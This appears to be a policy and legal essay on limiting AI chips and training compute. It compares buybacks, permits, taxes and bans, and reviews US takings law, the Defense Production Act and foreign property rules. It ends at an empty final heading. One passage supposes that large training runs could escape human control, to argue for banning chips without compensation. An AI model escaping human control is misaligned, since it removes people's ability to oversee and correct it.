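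Keeping people out of large-scale AI training is mainly a problem between countries. Within a country, a government could easily find the companies it wanted to license, because only a few can afford the largest training runs. Fishing grounds were also open to everyone until governments began to limit licences. But no government can license training in another country, and an AI catastrophe that began in either China or the United States could kill people in the other.

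The claim that chips determine risk is the weakest of the four, since the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that even training compute, a narrower measure than chip ownership, predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how widely a model is distributed and adopted. The report recommends using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) concedes that "compute is not harm", although it argues that governments should ration compute.

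A harbour where most of the boats are ferries might be a better comparison. It would make sense there to limit fishing licences rather than boats. Limiting AI training in the same way would require inspectors to distinguish it from inference, which may be harder than seeing whether a boat carries nets. If they can't, counting chips may be the best a government can do. The case for a public claim on every chip therefore gets weaker as inspection improves.

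AI risk also differs from overfishing in who would be harmed, and in this respect it is more like pollution. Ostrom found many communities that managed a fishery or an irrigation system themselves for generations, without selling it off or handing it to the state. The people who made the rules in those communities would have gone hungry if the rules had failed. An AI catastrophe would harm the developers, but also billions of people who have no say in what the developers do.

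Overall, the argument gives the public a fairly good claim to limit large training runs, and a poor one to limit chips as such.

### Who has to pay whom

Suppose a company expects to earn $3 billion from a training run, and the risk to everyone else amounts to $5 billion. If the company has a right to train, the public could offer it $4 billion to stop, and both sides would be better off. If the public has a right to safety, the company would have to offer at least $5 billion for permission, which is more than the run is worth to it. The run doesn't happen in either case, but the company gets the $4 billion only if it has the right to train.

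Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result whoever has the legal right, and the law decides only who pays. He used the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Coase emphasised that bargaining usually does cost something. Millions of people can't negotiate with an AI company, and each of them would prefer that somebody else paid. So if the company has the right to train a model and nobody can organise an offer to stop it, it trains the model even when the harm exceeds the profit. A government buyback uses tax money to make that offer.

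Coase's result also holds only if people value safety the same whether they are buying it or selling it, which is unlikely when their lives are at stake. A poor family can pay very little to avoid a 1% chance of death but might refuse any sum to accept one. If companies have a right to be paid for stopping, others also have a reason to acquire chips and threaten to start.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed added the question of who sets the price. Under a property rule, nobody can take the right without the holder's agreement, so the holder can name any price or refuse. Under a liability rule, someone else can take the right by paying a price that a court or an official sets. An inalienable right can't be sold. Their scheme gives five policies for compute.

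| Who has the right | How it is protected | Policy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Property rule | Voluntary buyback | Government, at a price owners accept |
| Chip owners | Liability rule | Compulsory purchase | Government, at an official valuation |
| The public | Property rule | No large training without a permit the government agrees to sell | Chip users |
| The public | Liability rule | Training allowed on payment of a tax or damages | Chip users |
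| The public | Inalienable | Outright ban | Nobody; owners bear the loss |

Calabresi and Melamed justified compulsory purchase as a solution to holdouts. If a city needs every plot in a valley for a park, each owner can refuse to sell until the city offers them most of the park's value. A government chip programme would face this problem if it needed most of the world's compute, since five companies own 71% of it. A programme that needed only a few per cent would have little of this problem, because the government could buy from another owner.

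Damages work badly when the harm is a catastrophe, because the company responsible couldn't pay for it and there might be no court left to make it pay. A tax collected in advance avoids this problem, but a rich enough company can pay the tax and train anyway. People who expect a catastrophe therefore tend to favour permits or a ban.

### The same cut, paid for in different ways

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose chip owners can together do 100 units of large-scale training a year. The least profitable unit earns $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $100 million. The government wants to limit training to 80 units. Every policy below can stop the 20 least profitable units, which would have earned $210 million in total.

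| Policy | Change for owners ($ million) | Change for the government ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 20 units at $20 million each | +190 | −400 |
| Tradable permits, given out free | −210 | 0 |
| Use cap without trading | −210 or worse | 0 |
| Tax of $20 million a unit | −1,810 | +1,600 |
| Permits sold at auction | −1,810 | +1,600 |

Owners are $2 billion better off under the purchase than under the tax. This difference is the full value of the right to train, at $20 million for each of 100 units. By choosing between the purchase and the tax, the government decides who owns that right, even if nobody discusses property.

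Unlike the other policies, a chip purchase removes inference capacity, which the table leaves out. Someone who worries only about training doesn't need most of what the purchase buys.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a pure use cap. States would forbid any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and would regulate those above 10²¹. They would have to report large concentrations of chips but would not have to pay the owners. Companies could not pay to exceed the limit, however valuable the training run. Miotti accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and would have states review the upper threshold every year, because dangerous systems will take less compute to build as methods improve.

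With a tax, the government sets the price and has to guess how much training will stop. If it had charged $10 million a unit in the example, only about ten units would have stopped. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that a limit on quantity is better when the harm rises steeply beyond some point. People who fear a catastrophe from AI usually describe its harm this way.

Taxes designed for other purposes would probably do little to limit compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce emissions. The charge for an H100 running at its full 700 watts all year would be about $320, roughly 1% of the chip's price, which the paper puts at $30,000. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models. A government could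 collect it where the customers are, even if the data centre is abroad. But the tax falls on sales, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use would pay nothing.

Permits fix the total amount of compute and let companies decide who trains. In Christoph's proposal, a regulator caps the compute available for high-stakes training runs and multiplies each developer's permit requirement by a risk factor. A developer with good safeguards might have a factor of 0.5 and need permits for only half of the compute it uses. Christoph models this on the European carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47% since 2005, though only after regulators tightened a cap that was at first so loose that prices collapsed. The carbon market has no real counterpart to the risk factor, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. With compute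 permits, someone would have to judge how dangerous each developer is, and the developer would have a large financial stake in the result.

Governments can also use permits to compensate companies without spending cash. Bornstein and Bedi note that many of the leading carbon markets give permits away, mainly to stop companies moving to places with looser rules. They propose a similar market for inference, with the aim of saving energy and helping smaller companies. In the simplest method of free allocation, grandfathering, company *i* receives

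*Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ*

where *Hᵢ* is its past use and *γ* is a fraction below one. With *γ* at 0.8, a company that used 10 of the 100 units in the example would receive 8 permits, worth $160 million at the market price. The government pays nothing, but it gives up the $1.6 billion it could have raised at auction. The alternative, benchmarking, gives a company permits in proportion to its current output at a standard level of efficiency. It rewards efficient companies, but the total grows as they produce more, so it can't guarantee a limit on risk unless the government scales everyone's share back.

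With grandfathering, the government also has to decide whose past use counts. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic rents all of it. If permits go to owners, SpaceXAI gets them and Anthropic has to buy them or pay a higher rent. If they go to users, Anthropic gets an asset for having rented SpaceXAI's chips. Companies that expect the scheme will also train more now to get more permits later, so the government should allocate permits based on a period that is already over.

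### What Plan A implies

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, which quotes it at length, the countries in the agreement would let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap in 2032 would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, which may refer to the whole economy.

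The compute cap is about 160 times the world's stock in mid-2026. If that stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and the United States kept its 72% share, the country would have around 7 billion H100-equivalents by mid-2032, and the cap would reduce that total by less than a third. The scenario assumes that, without a limit, AI would speed up production far beyond this trend.

Under Plan A, companies need permits to expand, and as Rodriguez and Cox explain, the proceeds fund a dividend to citizens. The public therefore owns the right to add compute, and anyone who wants to use that right has to pay. If all 80 million robot permits sold for about $200,000 each, as the scenario suggests, they would bring in $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each American, which is close to the planned 2032 dividend of $45,000.

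The same question arises between countries. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot caps will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because equal shares per person would shrink China's lead and the United States would object to shares based on existing numbers. For compute, the United States would presumably favour shares based on existing stock, and China shares based on population. If the two countries divided a fixed total, the United States would get about 88% by existing stock and about 20% by population. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay in defence of the plan, middle powers would also receive a share of compute as a condition of joining.

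Somebody also has to decide what the permitted compute may be used for. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for this beyond bargaining among governments according to their power. One of the plan's authors replies that even this would improve on the present situation, and invites better proposals. I think the objection is serious for any scheme in which the public owns the right, because the public can use it only through officials.

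### The case for strong private rights

Libertarians argue that owning a chip harms nobody. The owner bought it legally, and they think the state should punish fraud or sabotage when they happen instead of restricting a machine that people mostly use for other things. Montana wrote a version of this view into law in 2025 with a right-to-compute act. The economic argument for private ownership is that companies invest in data centres because they expect to keep the returns. If a government might later take the chips or charge for their use, lenders will ask for higher interest and some data centres will be built abroad.

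*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls it "senseless" to try to limit compute in the domestic economy. Ball warns that monitoring built into chips would at least create a security hole, and at worst let the government watch all AI computing. It might also push AI use into an underground market. Ball also argues that a central regulator would give lawyers, teachers, doctors and other professions whose work AI threatens a single office to lobby, and that they would have even more reason to lobby an agency that decided how much compute the country could have.

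According to the critique of Plan A, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing worldwide would come with a guarantee that providers keep no records of what consumers ask. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If most business and politics runs through AI, governments could read nearly all of it. The author who replied to the critique says the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

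These arguments are strong against a limit on all chips and weaker against permits for the largest training runs. Ball doesn't think punishing misuse afterwards is enough. If AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have to pursue each one, while the developer has little duty to prevent the next. Ball proposes that private bodies authorised by the government oversee the companies that develop the most advanced models.

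Owning something also doesn't usually include a right to endanger other people with it. Dynamite is private property, but its owner still needs a licence. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules for chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections. It guesses that chipmaking would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for strictness of regulation to about the 95th. That would be a real burden, but other industries already bear similar ones. People still disagree about whether the evidence of danger is good enough to justify it.

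### The case for shared compute

People who call for "public compute" usually want more compute for users who can't afford it. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) argues that compute has become an input to public goods such as scientific knowledge. Universities produce this knowledge but can't charge everyone who benefits from it, so they can't outbid companies for chips. On this view, chips remain private goods, and the state supplies them for the same reason it pays for laboratories.

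Existing programmes are small. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the NAIRR pilot, through which the American government and its partners give researchers access to computing, provides the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Meta's main AI laboratory used about 200 times as much at the end of 2025. The European Union has budgeted around €7 billion for shared supercomputers from 2021 to 2027. Researchers use them free of charge, and companies can use them if they publish their results. China is trying to connect its data centres into a national network that works like a public utility.

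A buyback could give researchers more computing power if the government kept the chips running. An agency that bought a million H100-equivalents and gave researchers 5% of them would provide ten times what NAIRR offered. If it destroyed the chips instead, the remaining ones would probably cost more to rent, and universities would be among the first customers to stop renting.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines how to share the income from AI. In its model, producing anything takes both physical capital, including chips and robots, and cognitive work. Once AI can do all the cognitive work, software is plentiful and hardware is the bottleneck, so almost all income eventually goes to whoever owns the hardware. Revenue from a tax on AI services would then shrink relative to the economy, while revenue from a tax on hardware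 would keep up. The paper also considers giving everyone shares in capital and banning their sale, because otherwise a few people would buy them up again.

The model assumes full automation and AI that does what people want, so it has little bearing on whether to limit compute now. But if its conclusions about ownership are right, a buyback that retired some chips and left the rest with their current owners would make those owners richer at public expense.

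### Making the remaining owners pay

When a government buys chips, owners who don't sell gain because their chips become scarcer. The government could recover some of that gain and use it to pay the sellers, which would spare taxpayers most of the cost.

The United States did this with fishing boats. In 2003 the National Marine Fisheries Service bought out part of the trawl fleet that catches groundfish (bottom-dwelling species such as sole and rockfish) off California, Oregon and Washington. It retired 91 boats and their permits, about a third of that fleet, for roughly $46 million, or about $500,000 a boat. Congress granted $10 million, and the government lent the industry the other $36 million. The remaining fishers were to repay the loan over 30 years through a fee of up to 5% of the value of their groundfish catch. Crab and shrimp fishers also repay part of it, because many of the retired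 boats had permits for those fisheries. The fishers approved the plan in a referendum.

The sellers had to give up fishing with those boats for good, so they could not take the boats to another fishery. The repayment was less well designed. Fees did not start until September 2005, and until then the debt grew at about 7% a year.

How much of a chip buyback could the remaining owners cover? Say the government buys a share *b* of all chips, and the price of a chip rises by a fraction *g* as a result. The remaining owners gain *(1 − b) × g* for every dollar's worth of chips there was at the start, and the purchase costs *b × (1 + g)* at the new price. The gain covers the cost only if

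*g ≥ b / (1 − 2b)*

For the government to buy and retire 10% of chips without taxpayers' money, chip prices would have to rise by 12.5%. For 20%, they would have to rise by a third. If the government buys half of the chips or more, no price rise is enough. For smaller purchases, whether prices would rise enough depends largely on how quickly manufacturers add new chips.

The gain would also be hard to measure. Semafor reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled within months without any buyback, so an owner could say that the market had raised the price. Companies such as Google use many of their chips themselves and have no rental income from them to tax. A flat fee for every registered chip would avoid both problems. If the American government bought a million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each and spread the cost over the 21 million or so left in the country, the fee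 would be about 3 cents per chip-hour for five years, before interest. The government couldn't spread the cost over 30 years, as the fishery loan did, because the chips would be scrapped long before then.

A referendum would work less well than it did for the fishers. If votes depended on how many chips a company owned, a few hyperscalers could decide the result, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, would have no vote but would pay higher rents. The hyperscalers might well vote yes, because the industry would be acting like a cartel, paying to retire some of its own capacity and then charging more for the rest. The government would need to decide for itself how many chips to buy.

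## When a government may take chips and when it must pay

Owners whose chips earn the most are the least willing to sell in a voluntary buyback. To control those chips, a government has to seize them, ban people from keeping them, or let owners keep them but restrict their use. Courts in most countries make governments pay for a seizure but let them impose many restrictions without paying, so the method a government chooses can greatly change how much it spends.

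Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Most disputes under this clause are about whether the government has taken anything.

### Buying and seizing

Buying chips from willing sellers raises few legal problems. An agency needs a statute that lets it buy them and money from Congress to pay for them. The seller gets the agreed price and is owed no further compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

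The president needs permission from Congress to seize chips. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized steel mills without it to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no power to do so. No current statute seems to give the president a general power to requisition AI chips from American owners, so Congress would probably have to pass one.

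The government would also have to pay. In the leading case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government has to pay when it takes movable goods, just as it does when it takes land. A 1937 law had allowed a committee made up largely of people in the raisin business to order growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge, to keep the market stable. The committee demanded 47% of the crop in 2002–03 and 30% the year after. It sold the raisins abroad or gave them away, and the growers shared any profit, but in one of those years there was none. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to take part and turned away the trucks the government sent. The government fined them the market value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus just over $200,000 for disobeying the order.

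The raisin programme was much like Sastry and colleagues' compute reserve, which would also hold back part of the supply but would pay fair market value for it. If the government didn't pay, a court that followed *Horne* would almost certainly order it to.

The Court also rejected two arguments against paying. The government said that the growers still had a share in any profits, but the Court counted that share only as part of the compensation. The government also said that the growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins when they could have made wine instead, but the Court replied that selling a crop is not a benefit granted by the government. On this reasoning, a government couldn't avoid paying for half of Google's chips by offering it a share of the rental income, or by making their surrender a condition of running a data centre.

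The second of these rules may have an exception. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require companies to disclose trade secrets in return for permission to sell pesticides, and in *Horne* it distinguished hazardous chemicals from raisins. The government's lawyers would presumably argue that training the most powerful AI models is more like selling pesticides than selling raisins. Even if a court agreed, the government could set such a condition only for companies that wanted a training permit.

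When the government pays, it pays for the property and usually not for the business that depended on it. *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026) discusses two examples. When the government seized land for the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an army test site, the landowner got nothing for the corn-growing and canning business that went with it. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government took over airport security, and the company Huntleigh lost its contracts with airlines. Huntleigh also got nothing, because the new law targeted the airlines' duty to provide security, not Huntleigh's property. If the government took the Colossus chips, Anthropic, as the tenant, could easily get nothing for its business, as Huntleigh did. Much would depend on whether Anthropic's contract gives it a lease on particular machines, which courts usually treat as property, or only a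 right to computing services.

### Restricting what chips do

The government again needs a statute to limit the use of chips, but it often doesn't have to pay. The standard test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts look at how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of action the government has taken. In that case, the city refused to let Penn Central build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal, which the company owned, because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled that the city owed Penn Central nothing, partly because the company could still run the station at a profit, as it had always expected to.

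Chip owners could still sell inference under a limit on training. If a cap stopped all of OpenAI's research and training, its suppliers would have to find other customers for about half of the chips it rents, and rents would fall. Courts have refused compensation for much bigger losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a brickyard owner challenged a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in the neighbourhood that had grown up around his yard. He lost, even though he said the ban had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

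The owners' best argument would be about their expectations, because they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, many of them for training, when no federal law limited training. The government could reply that it aimed to protect lives and treated every company alike. Its case would be weaker if it shut down one company and let its competitors carry on.

A restriction that leaves no profitable use falls under a stricter rule. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had bought two beachfront lots in 1986 to build houses, and two years later the state barred him from building any permanent home on them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless the owner never had a right to that use. A 95% loss in value doesn't trigger this rule, although the owner can still try the *Penn Central*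 test.

It also remarked that owners of goods should expect less protection. Because states have always regulated commerce closely, the owner of personal property ought to know that a new rule "might even render his property economically worthless". The Court added that this holds "at least" where the only productive use of the goods is to sell them or to manufacture them for sale. Without that qualification, the remark would let the government forbid all use of AI chips without paying. A chip in a data centre earns money by computing, so the remark fits the unsold chips in Nvidia's warehouses much better than those in Microsoft's servers.

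A temporary halt is harder to classify. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), officials had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they drew up a plan. The Court declined to treat this as a total loss, since the land would recover its value when the ban ended. A chip switched off for 32 months would not recover its value, because it would have missed a large part of its working life and newer chips would have made it less valuable. Owners would have a good argument that a long enough pause amounts to permanent confiscation, but the government would probably owe nothing for a pause of a few weeks.

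### Banning possession to prevent harm

If the government bans chips outright, the owners have to get rid of them. The most useful precedent for requiring this without payment is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia's red cedars carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple trees. The state ordered owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. It covered the cost of felling and let owners keep the wood, but paid nothing for the living trees. The Supreme Court upheld this because the state had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples and could choose to save the more valuable crop.

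A government that believed AI chips threatened millions of lives would seem to have a stronger reason than the apple growers did, but in *Lucas* the U.S. Supreme Court limited arguments based on preventing harm. A legislature can describe almost any rule as preventing harm, and the majority complained that accepting its word would only test "whether the legislature has a stupid staff". When a rule destroys all the value of land, the state can avoid paying only if it shows that existing law, usually nuisance law, already forbade the use.

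The opinion gives the example of a nuclear power station found to be on an earthquake fault. The state can order the owner to remove it without paying compensation, because nobody ever had a right to run a reactor there. A footnote adds that officials may destroy property without liability when necessary, for instance to stop a fire from spreading or avert another grave threat to life.

These are probably the best arguments for banning chips without compensation. If researchers established that large training runs with current methods were likely to escape human control, a data centre built for them would resemble the reactor on the fault. The owner would have bought the chips in good faith, but the Court accepts that new knowledge can make a previously permitted use unlawful. It would also consider how serious the harm is, how useful the activity is and how easily people could avoid the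 harm. The last factor weakens the case for a ban, since most chips are used to recommend videos or answer questions, and a limit on training, if inspectors could enforce it, would remove much of the danger at a lower cost to owners.

Orchard owners could see the cedars' disease and the damage it did. A judge in a chip case would instead have to weigh predictions that experts disagree about. The government would therefore be much more likely to avoid payment after a serious accident than before one.

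### The bump stock cases

Echeverria and Blumm (2016), two law professors, predicted that the raisin case would have consequences far beyond raisins. A federal ban on bump stocks soon tested that prediction. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In October 2017 a man armed with rifles that had bump stocks killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas. In December 2018 the Justice Department issued a rule that classed bump stocks as machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in at an office of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and the government paid them nothing. After that date, keeping one was a crime.

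The owners sued and at first they lost. Kaplan (2019), in *McCutchen v. United States*, dismissed one claim on the ground that the government was using its police power, the general power to protect health and safety, rather than taking property for public use. The appeal court reached the same result in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) on a narrower ground. The ban on machine guns was older than any of the bump stocks, so if it covered them, as both sides then assumed, their owners had never had a right to keep them. ATF had written ten letters between 2008 and 2017 stating that various bump stocks were legal, but it had warned in its handbook that it might change its position.

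The judges declined to decide when a government may use its police power to make people give up their goods without payment. They noted that the Supreme Court has held that the government may take property for public use only if it pays, and that "public use" covers everything the police power covers. If the government didn't have to pay when it acted under the police power, it's hard to see when it ever would.

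Other owners had meanwhile challenged the rule itself. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck the rule down. The appeal court's reason for refusing payment no longer applied, and the first group of owners revived their case. Judge Loren Smith refused to dismiss it in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2025). The government had argued that it took nothing, since the owners destroyed the bump stocks themselves. Smith answered that a legal demand backed by penalties is enough for a taking, as it was for the raisins.

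A month later, in *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let a claim over three bump stocks proceed. The government raised a police-power defence but later withdrew it. It also argued that the rule could not have taken anything because it was unlawful, but the court replied that officials' acts can usually amount to a taking if they fall within the officials' normal duties. A government that ordered companies to shred their chips could therefore have its order struck down and still have to pay for the chips.

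In June 2026, Smith allowed a larger claim by Slide Fire, the company that invented the modern bump stock. Slide Fire says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or $30 million to $102 million in total. Smith first had to decide who owned 73,000 of them, which a retailer had been holding for sale. Similar disputes would arise over chips that an owner had leased out or pledged to a lender.

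Slide Fire also wants compensation for the cost of destroying its stock and for ten patents that it says the rule made useless. Smith let both claims continue. If the patent claim succeeds and higher courts agree, a ban on making AI chips could require the government to pay Nvidia for its designs as well as its inventory. A buyout of the whole industry would then look less generous, because the government might have to pay much of the price even if it chose a ban instead.

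But none of these rulings has yet awarded the owners any money. The judges have decided only that the claims could succeed if the owners prove what they allege. In a separate case, a federal district court held that a state's ban on bump stocks was not a taking, according to Inverse Condemnation's *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026).

### How far chips resemble bump stocks

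Chip owners have a stronger claim than the bump stock owners had in 2021. No federal law that predates their purchases prohibits anything resembling an AI chip. The judges in *McCutchen* stressed that the machine-gun ban was very specific, and noted that a general law promising future regulation does not limit an owner's rights in the same way. Chips also have far more harmless uses than bump stocks. The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation raises a point of fairness from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that applies to both groups: the public shouldn't make a few owners bear the whole cost of something that benefits everyone.

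The government could make the argument that the appeal court left open. One of the judges would have decided against the bump stock owners under the police power, because he thought that strong property protections should not extend to "dangerous and unusual weapons". Some people might call a hundred thousand connected processors in one building a weapon, though few would say that of a single processor. The government could also rely on the Lucas exceptions for newly discovered dangers and for emergencies.

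A court would probably require payment if the government ordered companies to give up chips that were legal when they bought them, but probably not if it only limited the largest training runs. A court could rule either way on an order to destroy chips during a real emergency.

Congress could improve the government's position by acting before companies buy the chips. A statute could bar anyone from keeping more than a certain amount of compute once officials make a specific finding of danger. Anyone who bought chips after the law passed would own them subject to that condition, and the reasoning in *McCutchen* suggests that the government could enforce it without paying. The stock of AI chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If that continued, chips sold after the law passed would make up about 62% of the stock within one year and 85% within two, whereas a similar law for land would take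 decades to matter.

The condition would have to be about as precise as the machine-gun ban. It might still fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying land after a restriction takes effect doesn't automatically prevent a claim. Congress could also exempt existing chips, just as it let people keep the machine guns they already owned in 1986, which Smith notes was partly to avoid a large compensation bill. The exemption would be worth much less to chip owners than it was to gun owners, because their chips would be obsolete in a few years.

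### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Sastry and colleagues suggest it as a legal basis for their reserve. The president can use it to put government orders ahead of others and to control how suppliers distribute scarce materials. The companies are still paid for what they deliver.

The Act also authorises the government to buy industrial goods for its own use or for resale, which describes a compute reserve well. However, Congress granted this power so that presidents could maintain or expand industrial capacity for national defence. A court might accept that buying chips and leasing them out serves this purpose, but an agency would have trouble showing that buying chips to destroy them does.

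The Act originally also let the president requisition goods in return for compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The government can therefore require Nvidia to fill government orders first, but the Act gives it no general right to take chips that Meta has already installed.

An order under the Act can still come close to a seizure. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used the Act to order a hoarder in New York to hand over about 192,000 medical masks, and paid their pre-pandemic value. Before treating a working data centre's chips as a hoard, the government would have to show that the owner held more than the owner could reasonably use.

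Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists orders for baby formula, electricity and gas during California's energy crisis, and food and water after a hurricane in Puerto Rico. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Act to make AI companies report safety tests. The same order required them to report large computing clusters, which would have given the government part of the register it needs for a buyback. Donald Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term.

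In February 2026 his Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the AI company Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use within the week or lose its contract. Defence officials warned that they might also invoke the Act to use Anthropic's products without its consent. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe. The government's aim was to get more AI for the military rather than to reduce private holdings, but a future administration could make the same threat to persuade companies to sell their chips.

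Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They were still in use in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump invoked a section on voluntary agreements between companies and the government that month to speed up missile and ammunition production. The same section could help chipmakers plan a reserve together, but it would not force them to join.

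### State right-to-compute laws

Montana's right-to-compute act of 2025 gives chip owners more protection than the Fifth Amendment does. It requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the strict test that American courts apply to limits on free speech, which governments often fail. Under *Penn Central*, a restriction can be poorly tailored and still not require the government to pay compensation.

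An owner who wins under the Fifth Amendment usually gets money, while one who wins under the Montana act can keep using the chips. A Montana county that banned AI data centres because it disliked them would probably lose a challenge under the act, but a state rule against training models that help people make biological weapons would have a much better chance of surviving one.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, has offered a version to other states, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a constitutional amendment. Montana has few AI chips, so these laws would matter more in Virginia or Texas, which have many data centres.

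None of these laws could stop a federal purchase. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and an owner who sells willingly has lost no rights. But the state laws could make a federal seizure or ban more expensive, because federal courts look partly to state law to decide what an owner's property rights include. If a state has declared that people have a right to own and use computers, its chip owners can argue more confidently that AI training was never a nuisance there.

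### Holders in other countries

European countries also have to justify taking property, but they don't always have to pay its full price. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest and as the law provides. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects compensation reasonably related to the property's value, but it has accepted less than the market price in major economic reforms. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires fair compensation, paid in good time. When a government only restricts how property is used, judges ask whether it has struck a fair balance between the owner and the public, and the government often owes nothing.

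After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, Britain banned most handguns and paid owners for those they surrendered. A dealer in Liverpool complained that it had received nothing for the loss of its business, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in 2000. Under that precedent, a European government that compulsorily bought a cloud company's chips would probably not have to pay for the customers the company lost.

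Foreign owners may have further protection under investment treaties. Most of these treaties forbid a government to expropriate foreign investors unless it acts for a public purpose, doesn't discriminate, and pays prompt and adequate compensation. An investor can often take a claim to international arbitrators without going through the local courts. This could matter for American hyperscalers, which own data centres worldwide. Singapore, for example, has a trade agreement with the United States that includes these protections, so an American company could bring a claim if Singapore took its chips.

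The same treaties can cover a regulation that destroys most of an investment's value. Newer treaties usually exempt fair, non-discriminatory rules that protect health or safety, except in rare cases. When Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's restrictions on cigarette packaging, arbitrators ruled in 2016 that the restrictions were a legitimate use of the state's power to protect health. Arbitrators would probably treat a general limit on dangerous training the same way, but not a rule that closed foreign data centres and spared domestic ones.

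China's constitution also lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, but the state must compensate the owner. The Civil Code lets officials requisition goods in an emergency, such as a disaster or an epidemic, but they must return the goods after use and compensate the owner. Neither rule obviously covers a slow programme to retire chips, but the national legislature could easily pass a law that did. A Chinese company would have little chance of winning a suit against the central government over a national priority. If the owner is a state telecommunications company, any payment would mostly move money from one part of the state to another.

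The table gives the most likely position for each act. The first six rows are for the United States.

| Act | Authority needed | Duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from willing sellers | A statute and money from Congress | The agreed price |
| Ordering new chips ahead of other customers | The Defense Production Act | The price of the order |
| Seizing installed chips | Probably a new statute | Yes, normally market value |
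| Making owners surrender or destroy chips | A statute that clearly covers the chips | Probably, except perhaps in an emergency |
| Limiting large training runs | A statute | Probably not, if other profitable uses remain |
| Stopping all use for a time | A statute | Unlikely for weeks, increasingly likely for years |
| Taking chips in Europe | A law that serves the public interest | Yes, but sometimes less than market value |
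| Taking chips from an investor under a treaty | National law, a public purpose and equal treatment | Yes, promptly and adequately |
| Requisitioning chips in China | An emergency, or a new law | Yes in law, but hard to enforce |

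## Setting compensation by valuation

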